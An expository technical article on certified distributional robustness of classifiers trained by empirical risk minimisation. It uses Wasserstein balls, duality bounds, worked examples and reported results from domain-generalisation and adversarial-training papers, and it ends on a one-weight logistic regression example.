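# Certified distributional robustness of models trained by empirical risk minimisation: why the certified loss is high, and whether the worst-case distribution is harmful

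## What does a certificate against distribution shift say?

Certified distributional robustness is a guaranteed upper limit on a trained machine-learning model's average loss, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The limit holds for every data distribution within a stated distance of the one that supplied the training data. Researchers want such guarantees because the data a model is used on rarely match the data it was trained on. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car or drone that encounters camera blur or weather absent from its training images.

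The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training examples, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(z_i)$. Here $N$ is the number of examples, each example $z=(x,y)$ is a pair of an input and its label, and $\ell(z)$ is the model's loss on it. The training data come from the source distribution, and the model's average loss on that distribution is the source loss. The data the model is used on come from the target distribution, which does not appear in the ERM objective.

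A model trained by empirical risk minimisation often has a low loss on the source distribution but a very high certified loss, even for distributions close to the source. Whether this is a problem depends on what the certified loss measures.

### Distance between distributions

A guarantee must be defined over a specific set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. If this set included every distribution, the guarantee would be useless, because some distribution puts all its weight on the model's worst mistake. The set therefore usually includes only distributions near the source, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.

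Think of a distribution as a heap of earth. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of shovelling one heap into the shape of another, and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, note that computer scientists call it the "earth mover's distance" for this reason. Here the cost of moving an example is the square of the distance moved:

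$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(z,z_0)\big],\qquad c(z,z_0)=\begin{cases}\|x-x_0\|^2 & \text{if } y=y_0\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y_0.\end{cases}$$

The infimum is over all plans $\pi$ for moving the mass of $Q$, at points $z_0$, to the points $z$ of $P$. The square root turns the average squared distance back into a distance.

The infinite transport cost of changing a label follows *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, in which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) wanted to guard against changes to inputs only. (Their radius bounds the average cost, so their $\rho$ corresponds to $\rho^2$ here.) The infinite cost prevents an adversary from raising the loss just by relabelling a cat as a dog. It also puts any target with different class frequencies infinitely far from the source, because no mass can move between labels. A clinic where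 a disease is twice as common as in the training data falls outside every ball, however large, even if each scan looks just like the training scans.

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains all distributions within distance $\rho$ of the source. The worst-case loss is the supremum of the model's average loss over that ball. A worst-case distribution is one that attains this supremum or, since there may be no such distribution, comes arbitrarily close. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) handles cases where the supremum is not attained with a sequence of distributions in the ball whose losses approach it. The certified loss is a computed number meant to be at least the worst-case loss. Unlike the worst-case loss, which depends only on the model and the ball, the certified loss also depends on how it was computed.

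### The duality formula

Searching the ball directly would mean searching over infinitely many distributions, with no finite list of numbers to adjust. A duality theorem replaces the search with a choice of one number, $\gamma$:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim Q}\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

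The left side is the worst-case loss around the source $Q$. On the right, the robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is the highest value, over all ways of moving one example, of the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of the move. When $\gamma$ is large, the penalty on long moves outweighs any gain in loss, so the surrogate stays near the ordinary loss. When $\gamma$ is zero, moves carry no penalty and the surrogate equals the largest loss available anywhere with the same label. The term $\gamma\rho^2$ is the movement budget $\rho^2$ multiplied by the same $\gamma$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) stresses the practical gain of reducing the problem from infinitely many dimensions to a single scalar, provided one can compute the average surrogate.

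Any $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound. By definition, the surrogate $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is at least $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ for every $z$, so $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. We then average both sides over a transport plan from the source to any distribution $P$ in the ball. The left side becomes the model's loss on $P$. The plan can be chosen so that the average transport cost is at most $\rho^2$, or as close to it as we like, so the right side gives the expression in the braces as an upper bound.

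The same argument shows that a bound has slack if the examples do not move to the places that maximise their surrogates, and more slack if the moves leave part of the budget unspent while $\gamma$ is positive. Equality needs a $\gamma$ at which the best moves use up the budget exactly. Sinha and colleagues instead fix $\gamma$, find the best move for every example, and set the radius to the average transport cost of those moves. The bound for that $\gamma$ is exact at that radius.

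Gao and Kleywegt proved that some penalty $\gamma$ always gives equality for upper semicontinuous losses, a class that includes the error rate of a continuous classifier if points on the decision boundary count as errors. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the necessary and sufficient condition. At every positive penalty, maximising example by example and then averaging must give the same value as choosing the best joint plan for all examples at once. When that holds, the formula is exact at every positive radius and some $\gamma$ attains the minimum.

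Nobody has the source distribution, only a sample from it. For bounded losses, Sinha and colleagues proved that the bound computed on $n$ training examples, plus an error term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, also covers the ball around the true source with high probability. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. As an alternative, they centre the ball on the test set. Duality holds for any centre, so this bound needs no error term, but it covers only distributions near those test examples.

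### Four points and a boundary

In this example, a model correctly classifies four equally weighted points whose margins, or distances from its only decision boundary, are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The zero-one loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. A point on the boundary counts as an error. The source loss is 0%. The radius is $\rho=0.5$, which gives a budget of $\rho^2=0.25$ in average squared distance.

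An adversary with this budget causes the most error by moving the examples nearest the boundary first. Moving the nearest example to the boundary uses its weight times its squared margin, $\frac14\times 0.25=0.0625$, and leaves 0.1875. Moving the whole of the next example would use $\frac14\times 1=0.25$, so the remaining budget is enough to move only three quarters of its mass. The worst-case error is therefore $25\%+\frac34\times 25\%=43.75\%$.

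Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that this greedy procedure is optimal for any finite set of points. The task is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited bag with the goods that give the most value per unit of weight and may cut the last item. Splitting an example means that the worst-case distribution puts three quarters of that example's probability at the boundary and leaves the rest where it was. Gao and Kleywegt proved more generally that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ data points, there is one with at most $N+1$ locations, in which at most one point's mass is split. The worst-case distribution here has five locations.

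The dual gives the same number. For an example at margin $d$, the maximum is reached either by leaving it in place, which gives a loss of 0, or by moving it to the boundary, which gives a loss of 1 minus the penalty $\gamma d^2$. Its surrogate is therefore $\max\{0,\,1-\gamma d^2\}$, a formula that Mehra and colleagues use to certify accuracy. The bounds for several values of $\gamma$ are as follows.

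| Price $\gamma$ | Budget term $\gamma\rho^2$ | Average surrogate | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 34.375% | 46.875% |
| 1 | 25% | 18.75% | 43.75% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Every row gives a valid upper bound on the model's worst-case error, but only $\gamma=1$ gives the exact value. At $\gamma=1$, moving the example with margin 1 and leaving it alone have the same value, so the adversary can move just enough of its mass to use the whole budget. At $\gamma=2$, only the nearest example is worth moving. Moving it uses $0.0625 = 0.25^2$ of the budget, so the bound is exact for a ball of radius 0.25 and loose for a ball of radius 0.5.

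### A limit on each move, or on the average move

Most work on adversarial examples concerns pointwise attacks, in which an adversary may move each example by at most a fixed distance. With a limit of 0.5, a pointwise attack on the four points reaches only the nearest one and produces 25% error. The distributional attack produces 43.75% error because its limit applies only to the average, so it can leave the two far examples in place and use their share of the budget on the example at distance 1.

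A pointwise attack of size $\rho$ can't raise the average loss more than the worst distribution in the ball of radius $\rho$ does, since moving every example by at most $\rho$ keeps the average squared move within $\rho^2$. Sinha and colleagues bound the pointwise loss by the worst-case loss, and the worst-case loss by the dual bound at any $\gamma$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, shows that if the distance between distributions is measured by the largest move instead of the average, the worst-case loss over the ball equals the average loss under the best pointwise attack.

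The difference can be much larger than in the example. If all four margins were 0.6, a pointwise attack of size 0.5 would fail on every example and the pointwise error would be 0%, yet the budget of 0.25 would be enough to move $0.25/0.36\approx 69\%$ of the mass to the boundary. A pointwise error of 0% at some radius therefore does not guarantee that the distributional error at the same radius is low.

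Image classifiers show the effect too. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a network that correctly classifies 84.59% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. When no pixel in any image could change by more than 8/255, the strongest attack they tried cut accuracy to 55.54%. When the same limit applied instead to the root-mean-square move across images, accuracy fell to 25.19%.

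Those figures are error rates, while many published certificates bound cross-entropy, the loss most used in training. Cross-entropy also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, so a high certified value need not mean many errors. For example, a two-class model that always scores the right label just above the other never errs, but its cross-entropy is close to $\log 2\approx 0.69$ everywhere. Le and colleagues proved that, at every positive radius and for suitable data, a model with no errors anywhere in the ball has a higher worst-case cross-entropy than a model whose worst-case error is close to 100%.

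### Small certified robustness

Mehra and colleagues write that models trained by ERM "achieve small certified distributional robustness". "Small" describes the radius within which the certified loss stays acceptable, because that loss is already high at a short distance from the source. For the four points, someone who can tolerate 25% error gets a certificate out to radius 0.25, and someone who can tolerate 50% gets one out to about 0.56.

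Part of this is due to the shape of the curve. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss is an increasing, concave function of the budget $\rho^2$, so no later unit of budget adds more loss than the first. In the example, error rises at a rate of 4 per unit of budget while the nearest point is moving, then at 1, $\frac14$ and $\frac19$. These rates are one over the squared margins, and they are also the optimal values of $\gamma$ at each stage. The initial steepness therefore depends on the correctly classified examples closest to the boundary, and how long it lasts depends on how much mass they carry.

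Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which all the source data sit at a single point where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. The source loss is 0, but the worst-case loss is 1 at every positive radius, because moving the data even slightly off that point raises the loss to 1. A certified loss of 1 is therefore correct for this model, and no improvement in the mathematics could lower it.

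### Two meanings of "loose"

People call a certificate loose when its number seems too high, and this covers two different complaints. One is that the certified loss is far above the source loss. That difference is the gap. The other is that the certified loss is far above the true worst-case loss. That difference is the slack, and a bound with no slack is tight. Since

$$\text{gap}=(\text{worst-case loss}-\text{source loss})+\text{slack},$$

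a wide gap can come from a fragile model, from a poor computation, or from both.

The four points at $\gamma=1$ have a gap of 43.75 percentage points and no slack. At $\gamma=2$ the gap is 62.5 points, of which 18.75 are slack. A narrow gap can also be mostly slack. If all four points are at distance 10 from the boundary and $\rho$ stays at 0.5, the worst-case error is 0.25%. A poorly chosen $\gamma=0.04$ gives a certified bound of 1%, so three quarters of the gap is slack caused by the choice of $\gamma$.

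Mehra and colleagues found certified losses well above the losses they measured on actual shifted data. They argue that this gap "does not imply that the certification results are not tight", and that it shows that distributions with much higher loss exist. The example confirms the first claim, but the gap alone does not establish the second. The second claim follows if the computation reached the minimum on the right of the duality formula, with every surrogate maximised, which needs to be checked for neural networks. Otherwise, the direct way to show that a bad distribution exists is to construct one. Le and colleagues use the fact that the model's loss on any distribution inside the ball is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An attack that finds such a distribution therefore bounds the worst-case loss from below, while the certificate bounds it from above.

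A high certified loss also does not predict high loss on a given target, inside the ball or outside it. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) formally makes the point that membership of the ball is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee to hold. If the example at distance 3 is moved 10 units further from the boundary, the new distribution lies at distance 5 from the source, ten times the radius, but the model's error on it is still 0%.

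### Three readings of a high certified loss

Suppose a model has a source error near zero and a certified error of 62.5% at a small radius. The bound may be weak, with the actual worst-case loss far lower. In that case, the certified error is high because of how it was calculated, and the remedy is a better calculation.

Perhaps the bound is sound and a damaging distribution exists mathematically, but would not arise in practice. In the mathematics, the adversary can treat each example separately, move exactly the right fraction of one of them, and keep an input's original label however much the move alters the input. Shifts caused by weather, new cameras or changing customers are not coordinated in this way. Mehra and colleagues measure distance in representation space, the space of a network's internal features, and acknowledge that the worst-case distribution there may also contain feature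 values that no input produces.

If the model could meet the damaging distribution in deployment, because an attacker or ordinary change in the world could produce it, the certificate is a warning. The people responsible then have a reason to retrain the model or restrict its use.

One certificate can combine all of these. Of the 62.5% certified at $\gamma=2$ in the example, 18.75 points are slack, and a distribution inside the ball attains the remaining 43.75. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.5 could cause 25 of those 43.75 points. The other 18.75 require a shift that moves inputs of one particular kind twice as far, three times out of four, and the geometry of the ball doesn't show how likely that is.

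## How large is the gap for models not trained for the worst case?

The remark that ERM gives small certified robustness comes from a paper on domain generalisation. Researchers in this field train a model on data from a few related domains, such as cartoons and sketches, and want it to work on a domain it has never seen, such as photographs. They usually test the model on one or two held-out domains. Mehra and colleagues doubted that these results show much about how a model performs on other domains, so they also computed a certified loss for each model. Their paper reports certified losses alongside losses on real shifted data.

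### Cert-DG

Their algorithm, Cert-DG, works in representation space. A network first turns an image $x$ into a list of features $g(x)$, and a last linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ then turns the features into class scores. Cert-DG moves only the features, so the robust surrogate for an example with features $z_0$ and label $y_0$ is

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(Wz+b,\,y_0)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big\}.$$

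It is much easier to search for the worst $z$ through one linear layer than for the worst image through the whole network. For a chosen radius $\rho$, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Place every source example at its own features and pick a starting value of $\gamma$.
2. For each example in a batch, take one gradient step that increases the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance from the starting point.
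3. Compare the average squared move in the batch with the budget $\rho^2$. If the examples have moved too far, raise $\gamma$. If they have budget left, lower it.
4. Repeat over all batches, with each example continuing from where it last stopped.
5. Return $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average surrogate.

This takes about a minute on a graphics processor for 1,000 examples and one radius. The result is an upper bound only if the gradient steps found the best move for every example.

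### A unit of distance

Raw distances between features can't be compared across networks. Multiplying a network's features by ten and dividing its last-layer weights by ten makes every distance in its representation space ten times larger without changing any prediction.

Mehra and colleagues therefore measure distance in a unit taken from the model. For each source example, they use an attack to find the nearest point in representation space that the last layer misclassifies. These points form the nearest distribution on which the model's accuracy is zero. The unit, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, is the distance from the source to that distribution. The normalised distance of any other distribution is its Wasserstein distance from the source divided by $\rho_{\text{adv}}$.

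For the four points with margins 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the unit of normalised distance is the root-mean-square margin, $\sqrt{(0.25+1+4+9)/4}\approx 1.89$. The radius of 0.5 is a normalised distance of about 0.26, at which the worst-case error was 43.75%. At a normalised distance of 1, the worst-case error is 100% for every model, because the unit is the distance at which accuracy can reach zero.

Normalising also hides how wide the margins are. For error rates, the normalised curve depends only on how unevenly the margins are spread. If all four margins doubled, the model would be twice as hard to fool, but the unit would double too, so the worst-case error at each normalised distance would stay the same.

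### Certified loss and loss on new domains

Mehra and colleagues used three benchmarks and trained on two domains from each:

- Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. They trained on 0° and 15°, with 1,000 images from each.
- PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles. They trained on cartoons and sketches and held out art and photos.
- VLCS has 10,729 images in five classes, drawn from four older datasets. They trained on Caltech101 and SUN09.

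Each of the four training methods compared minimises the loss on the source domains plus an extra term, rather than a worst-case loss. Wasserstein matching (WM) penalises the Wasserstein distance between the features of the source domains. G2DM and CDAN train additional networks to predict which domain an image's features came from, and train the main network to make those predictions fail. VREX penalises differences between the losses on the source domains.

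The table gives their results for two of the methods. The losses are cross-entropy, and each certified loss is for a ball just large enough to reach the target in that row.

| Method | Target | Accuracy | Loss on target | Certified loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 30° | 92.11% | 0.26 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| WM | 45° | 65.59% | 1.21 | 3.76 | 2.55 |
| WM | Art | 73.24% | 0.82 | 2.63 | 1.82 |
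| WM | Photo | 91.55% | 0.35 | 2.14 | 1.79 |
| G2DM | 30° | 93.86% | 0.24 | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| G2DM | 45° | 70.58% | 1.25 | 7.21 | 5.97 |
| G2DM | Art | 75.68% | 1.16 | 11.57 | 10.41 |
| G2DM | Photo | 89.64% | 0.45 | 11.23 | 10.78 |

A model that ignores its input and gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of $\log 10\approx 2.30$ on the ten digits and $\log 7\approx 1.95$ on the seven PACS classes, whatever the target. Seven of the eight certified losses are above that level, all except WM at 30°.

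Cross-entropy can also be converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right label. At 45°, a loss of 1.21 corresponds to about 30%, and the certified loss of 3.76 to about 2%. For G2DM on Art, the probability falls from about 31% to roughly 1 in 100,000 at the certified loss of 11.57. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so much of that average could come from a minority of examples that the model gets wrong with extreme confidence.

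The loss on a target predicts the certified loss poorly. WM and G2DM have almost the same loss at 45°, 1.21 and 1.25, but G2DM's certified loss is nearly twice as high. Mehra and colleagues attribute the difference to WM's penalty, which reduces the same kind of distance that the certificate uses. The balls over which the two losses are certified also differ in size, because the distance between the source and the 45° images depends on the network.

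### Other shifts at the same distance

The two held-out domains might have been easy, so Mehra and colleagues created more targets by adding noise, blur, fog and other common corruptions to test images from the source domains. They varied the severity of the corruptions to vary the distance from the source. They also attacked a WM model on Rotated MNIST with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss while keeping every example within a fixed distance of its starting point. One version of the attack changed the images, and the other changed the features directly.

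The certified loss was well above the loss on all of these, even near the source distribution. Part of the gap between the certified loss and the loss under PGD is expected, because PGD is a pointwise attack.

Accuracy also varied a lot between targets at the same distance. For a G2DM model trained on PACS, it ranged from 75% to 90% at a normalised distance of about 1.2. Accuracy is zero on some distribution at distance 1, so the ball of radius 1.2 contains such a distribution. A certified error of 100% would therefore be correct for this model in representation space, but its error on the domains the researchers tested at that distance was 10% to 25%.

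### The missing ERM row

The appendix sentence concerns ERM, but every model in the table was trained with a domain-generalisation method, so the results can't be assumed to hold for ERM. Replacing WM's extra term with G2DM's multiplies the certified loss by two to five, so removing the term altogether could also change the loss a lot, in either direction.

VREX is probably the closest substitute for ERM. It minimises the average loss over the source domains plus the variance of their losses. When a network fits both domains almost perfectly, the two losses are nearly equal, so the variance almost vanishes and the training is close to ERM. Mehra and colleagues found high certified losses for VREX models too, higher than for WM, but plotted them without tabulating them. This indirectly supports the claim about ERM.

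The table's differences also start from the loss on the target domain, whereas the gap defined earlier starts from the source loss, so the true gap is probably wider. If the source loss for WM at 45° lies between zero and the target loss of 1.21, the gap lies between 2.55 and 3.76. The same reasoning gives a gap between 10.41 and 11.57 for G2DM on Art.

### A direct comparison with ERM

Sinha and colleagues trained a plain ERM model and compared it with models trained against attacks. Their own method, WRM, minimises the average robust surrogate instead of the average loss. At each training step, it takes an example, moves it by 15 gradient steps towards the point that maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved, and updates the network's parameters on the moved example. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

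The first experiment used points in a plane. The inner class lay within about 1.09 of the centre and the outer class beyond about 1.84, so any boundary in the empty band between them classifies all the data correctly. ERM produced a boundary that was closer to the data in some directions than in others. WRM, in a network with smooth activation functions, produced a nearly circular boundary further from the centre. About 70% of the data belonged to the inner class, so a boundary further from that class leaves fewer points that an adversary can push across it with a small shift.

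The second experiment used MNIST digits and five training methods: ERM, WRM and three other kinds of adversarial training. All five models reached at least 99% test accuracy, so they differed little on ordinary test data. Under PGD attacks, all four adversarially trained models made fewer errors than the ERM model, and WRM made the fewest.

Sinha and colleagues also moved the test examples at a range of fixed values of $\gamma$, as they do for their certificate, and recorded the average squared distance moved, $\hat\rho_{\text{test}}$. This distance differed by orders of magnitude between the training methods at nearly every $\gamma$ and was smallest for WRM.

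This quantity puts a floor under the gap. An example can always stay where it is at no cost, so if it moves, its loss must rise by at least $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. Averaged over the test set,

$$\text{loss after the moves}\;\ge\;\text{loss before the moves}+\gamma\,\hat\rho_{\text{test}}.$$

The moved examples form a distribution inside the ball with budget $\hat\rho_{\text{test}}$, so the gap at that budget, around the test set, is at least $\gamma\hat\rho_{\text{test}}$. Because the worst-case loss is concave in the budget, it rises at a rate of at least $\gamma$ up to that budget. This range of budgets is wider for the ERM model than for WRM. The experiment is direct evidence that an ERM model with excellent accuracy can have a more fragile loss than a robustly trained one. It does not give a certified loss for the ERM model, because Sinha and colleagues plotted their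 certificate only for WRM.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proves lower and upper bounds on the gap for any model, however it was trained. The bounds depend only on how fast the loss can grow as each example moves. The lower bound gives every example an equal share of the budget, and the upper bound assumes that every example's loss can grow as fast as the worst one's. For the four points at radius 0.5, the bounds are 33.5% and 100%, and the exact gap is 43.75%. An ERM network's gap could be bounded in the same way if its growth rates could be computed.

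### Robust training as an intervention

If the training objective causes high certified losses, changing it while keeping the data and the architecture should lower them. Mehra and colleagues tried this with DR-DG, which adds a worst-case term to any domain-generalisation method. DR-DG computes the unit $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ for the current network and sets the radius to a chosen multiple $F$ of it. It then moves the features as Cert-DG does, and updates the network to reduce the loss on the moved features along with the original method's loss.

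The next table shows the effect of the largest multiple they tabulated, 1.5 for the digits and 0.75 for PACS.

| Method | Target | Certified loss, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 30° | 1.87 → 0.87 | 92.11% → 86.90% |
| WM | 45° | 3.76 → 1.77 | 65.59% → 54.46% |
| WM | Art | 2.63 → 1.53 | 73.24% → 74.23% |
| WM | Photo | 2.14 → 1.27 | 91.55% → 89.41% |
| G2DM | 30° | 4.54 → 1.48 | 93.86% → 87.94% |
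| G2DM | 45° | 7.21 → 2.84 | 70.58% → 60.08% |
| G2DM | Art | 11.57 → 8.26 | 75.68% → 70.65% |
| G2DM | Photo | 11.23 → 8.29 | 89.64% → 85.74% |

Every certified loss fell, so the data and architecture alone do not explain how high the losses were originally. But the true worst-case loss may have fallen by less, because DR-DG trains on points from nearly the same search that Cert-DG uses for certification. This training can lower the certified loss by making the network less fragile, but it can also do so by bringing the bound closer to the true worst-case loss, or by producing a network on which the gradient search stops before it finds the worst move. In that last case, the reported loss is too low.

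The radius may have changed as well. Mehra and colleagues observed that corrupted images lay closer to the source after DR-DG training. If the same happened to the 45° digits, the certified loss of 1.77 is for a smaller ball than the original 3.76. A smaller radius can't fully explain the drop, because they also compared the models at equal normalised distances and found that the certified loss was still lower after DR-DG training at most of them. However, the unit of distance in that comparison comes from each model's own margins.

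An attack can help to separate these explanations because it finds bad inputs without relying on the certificate. Sinha and colleagues found that their WRM model made fewer errors than the ERM model under PGD attack, so at least part of the improvement on MNIST is a real reduction in fragility. They also found that their certificate was almost tight for a WRM model near the radius reached in training. The same can't be assumed for ERM models, because WRM training favours the kind of loss surface on which the certificate works well.

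A narrower gap is not always an improvement. For WM at 30°, DR-DG cut the difference between certified and target loss from 1.61 to 0.26, but about a quarter of that reduction came from the target loss rising from 0.26 to 0.61. A model that gives every class equal probability would have no gap, but it would be useless for prediction.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

At 45°, DR-DG lowered WM's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Accuracy rose slightly on Art but fell in the other seven rows of the table. DR-DG models also did slightly worse on the source domains and on corrupted images. Someone who expects shifts like those corruptions would give up a little accuracy for protection against other distributions.

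Sinha and colleagues' models all stayed above 99% accuracy on MNIST, so robust training caused hardly any visible loss of accuracy. But the task was easy, and they trained for small perturbations. WRM's guarantees hold only when $\gamma$ is large, which means a small radius, and it did worse than other adversarial training methods against large perturbations.

Random noise can lower the bound without any change to the network's weights. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and averages the network's outputs. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* that its worst-case loss is no higher than that of the unsmoothed network at the same radius. This is because the distributions that already include the noise are only some of the distributions in the ball, and the supremum over a subset can't be larger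 than the supremum over the whole ball.

In practice, adding noise only at test time gave an MNIST model from standard training almost no defence against attacks in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Noise helped when they used it during training. They then combined it with a worst-case search that finds the change to the input that does the most damage on average over several draws of noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, this method, called noisy adversarial learning, reached 66.93% accuracy under attack and 85.44% on clean images, compared with 22.99% and 88.50% for training with noise alone. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because two of their tables give 64.66% and 39.22% for what appears to be the same configuration at attack radius 1.

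### Robust overfitting

A model trained on the worst-case loss can also lose robustness as training continues. In this effect, called robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on new data peaks partway through training and then declines. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that Wasserstein-based training suffers from it nearly as much as pointwise adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from a peak of 53.23% to 46.60% by the end of training for the Wasserstein method, and from 52.91% to 45.16% for the pointwise method.

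They attribute the decline to statistical error. The training ball is centred on a finite sample, and a network can become robust around those examples without becoming robust around new ones. The error term that Sinha and colleagues left out of their plots covers this difference. A low certified loss around the training set is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same loss around a held-out test set.

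Liu and colleagues responded by enlarging the uncertainty set. After moving the examples, their adversary can also change their weights, within a limit called the statistical budget. This reduced the decline to about 3.4 points, from 51.95% to 48.58%. The peak was lower than the ordinary Wasserstein method's, so the ordinary method would do better if training could be stopped at the right moment. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 84.8% with no statistical budget to 80.4% with a budget of 0.2.

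### Networks trained against pointwise attacks

Large gaps also occur in models that were not trained by ERM. Several recent experiments on distributional attacks start from networks that already resist pointwise attacks. For example, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) takes five such networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and trains them further against distributional attacks.

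Le and colleagues attacked a robustly trained network that classifies 73.85% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. When the root-mean-square perturbation across images was limited to 8/255, one of their attacks cut accuracy to 14.70%. When the same limit applied to the average perturbation, which lets an adversary perturb a few images much more, accuracy fell to 1.86%.

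## Why does minimising average loss leave nearby distributions with high loss?

The ERM objective depends only on the model's loss at the training examples, not on the loss at nearby points. Two models can therefore have the same average loss even if, a short distance from the data, one model's loss stays flat and the other's climbs steeply. The second model has a higher worst-case loss over nearby distributions, but ERM does not penalise it for this.

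### The slope of the loss

For a small radius, the duality formula shows what the ERM objective leaves out. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so moving an input by $\delta$ adds about $\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$ to it. The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. After we subtract the penalty $\gamma\|\delta\|^2$, the best move has length $\|\nabla_x\ell\|/2\gamma$, and the robust surrogate is about $\ell+\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2/4\gamma$. Putting this into the duality formula and choosing the best $\gamma$ gives

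$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2}+o(\rho),$$

where $o(\rho)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\rho$. The second term is the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the data. ERM minimises only the first term.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved this expansion for balls centred on a sample, provided the gradient does not change too abruptly between inputs. They connected it to regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to make a model do better on new data. For small radii, training on the worst-case loss is roughly ERM plus a penalty on the slope.

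When the ball limits the average squared distance moved, the penalty is the root-mean-square slope of the loss, according to *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). When the ball limits the average distance, the penalty is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is its steepest slope anywhere.

### Models that tie on average loss

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* that, as the radius $\rho$ grows from zero, the lowest worst-case loss that any model in a class can reach rises at the same initial rate as the lowest that an ERM minimiser can reach. That rate is the smallest root-mean-square slope of the loss among the models that minimise the average loss. Robust training that accepts a higher average loss to get a flatter model therefore lowers the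 worst-case loss only by an amount that shrinks faster than $\rho$.

If exactly one model minimises the average loss, robust training can hardly improve on it at very small radii, which weakens the case against ERM. But a large network can fit its training data equally well in many ways, and the ERM objective does not distinguish between them. How quickly the worst-case loss rises with the radius then depends on which one the training algorithm finds.

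A model's regret on a target distribution is its loss there minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could have there. Fiechtner and Blanchet showed that the first-order term of the regret is zero at the ERM solution, a result summarised in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026). To first order, then, even a model trained on the target itself would have no lower loss on it.

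Bartl and colleagues assume that some model attains the lowest average loss and that the robust solutions approach such a model as the radius shrinks. This assumption often fails for classification with cross-entropy, even when the model has a single weight.

### A model with one weight

Suppose there are two training examples, $x=+1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$. Logistic regression with weight $w$ gives the label $+1$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The loss on each example is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, and the decision boundary is at 0 for every positive $w$. Raising $w$ makes the model more confident and lowers the loss towards zero, but no finite $w$ reaches zero, so ERM has no minimiser.

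Now let an adversary move the data by an average distance of at most $\rho=0.1$. Gao and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is exactly

$$\log(1+e^{-w})+\rho w.$$

The loss never rises by more than $w$ per unit of distance, so moving the data an average distance of $\rho$ adds at most $\rho w$ to the average loss. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a small share of the data a long way, because the slope is almost exactly $w$ far on the wrong side of the boundary. With $w=10$, moving 1% of the data a distance of 10 raises the average loss to 0.9.

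If gradient descent with very small steps starts at $w=0$, it reaches weight $w$ at time $e^w+w-1$. The table shows the losses along the way.

| Weight $w$ | Training time | Source loss | Worst-case loss at $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 10.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 22,035 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |
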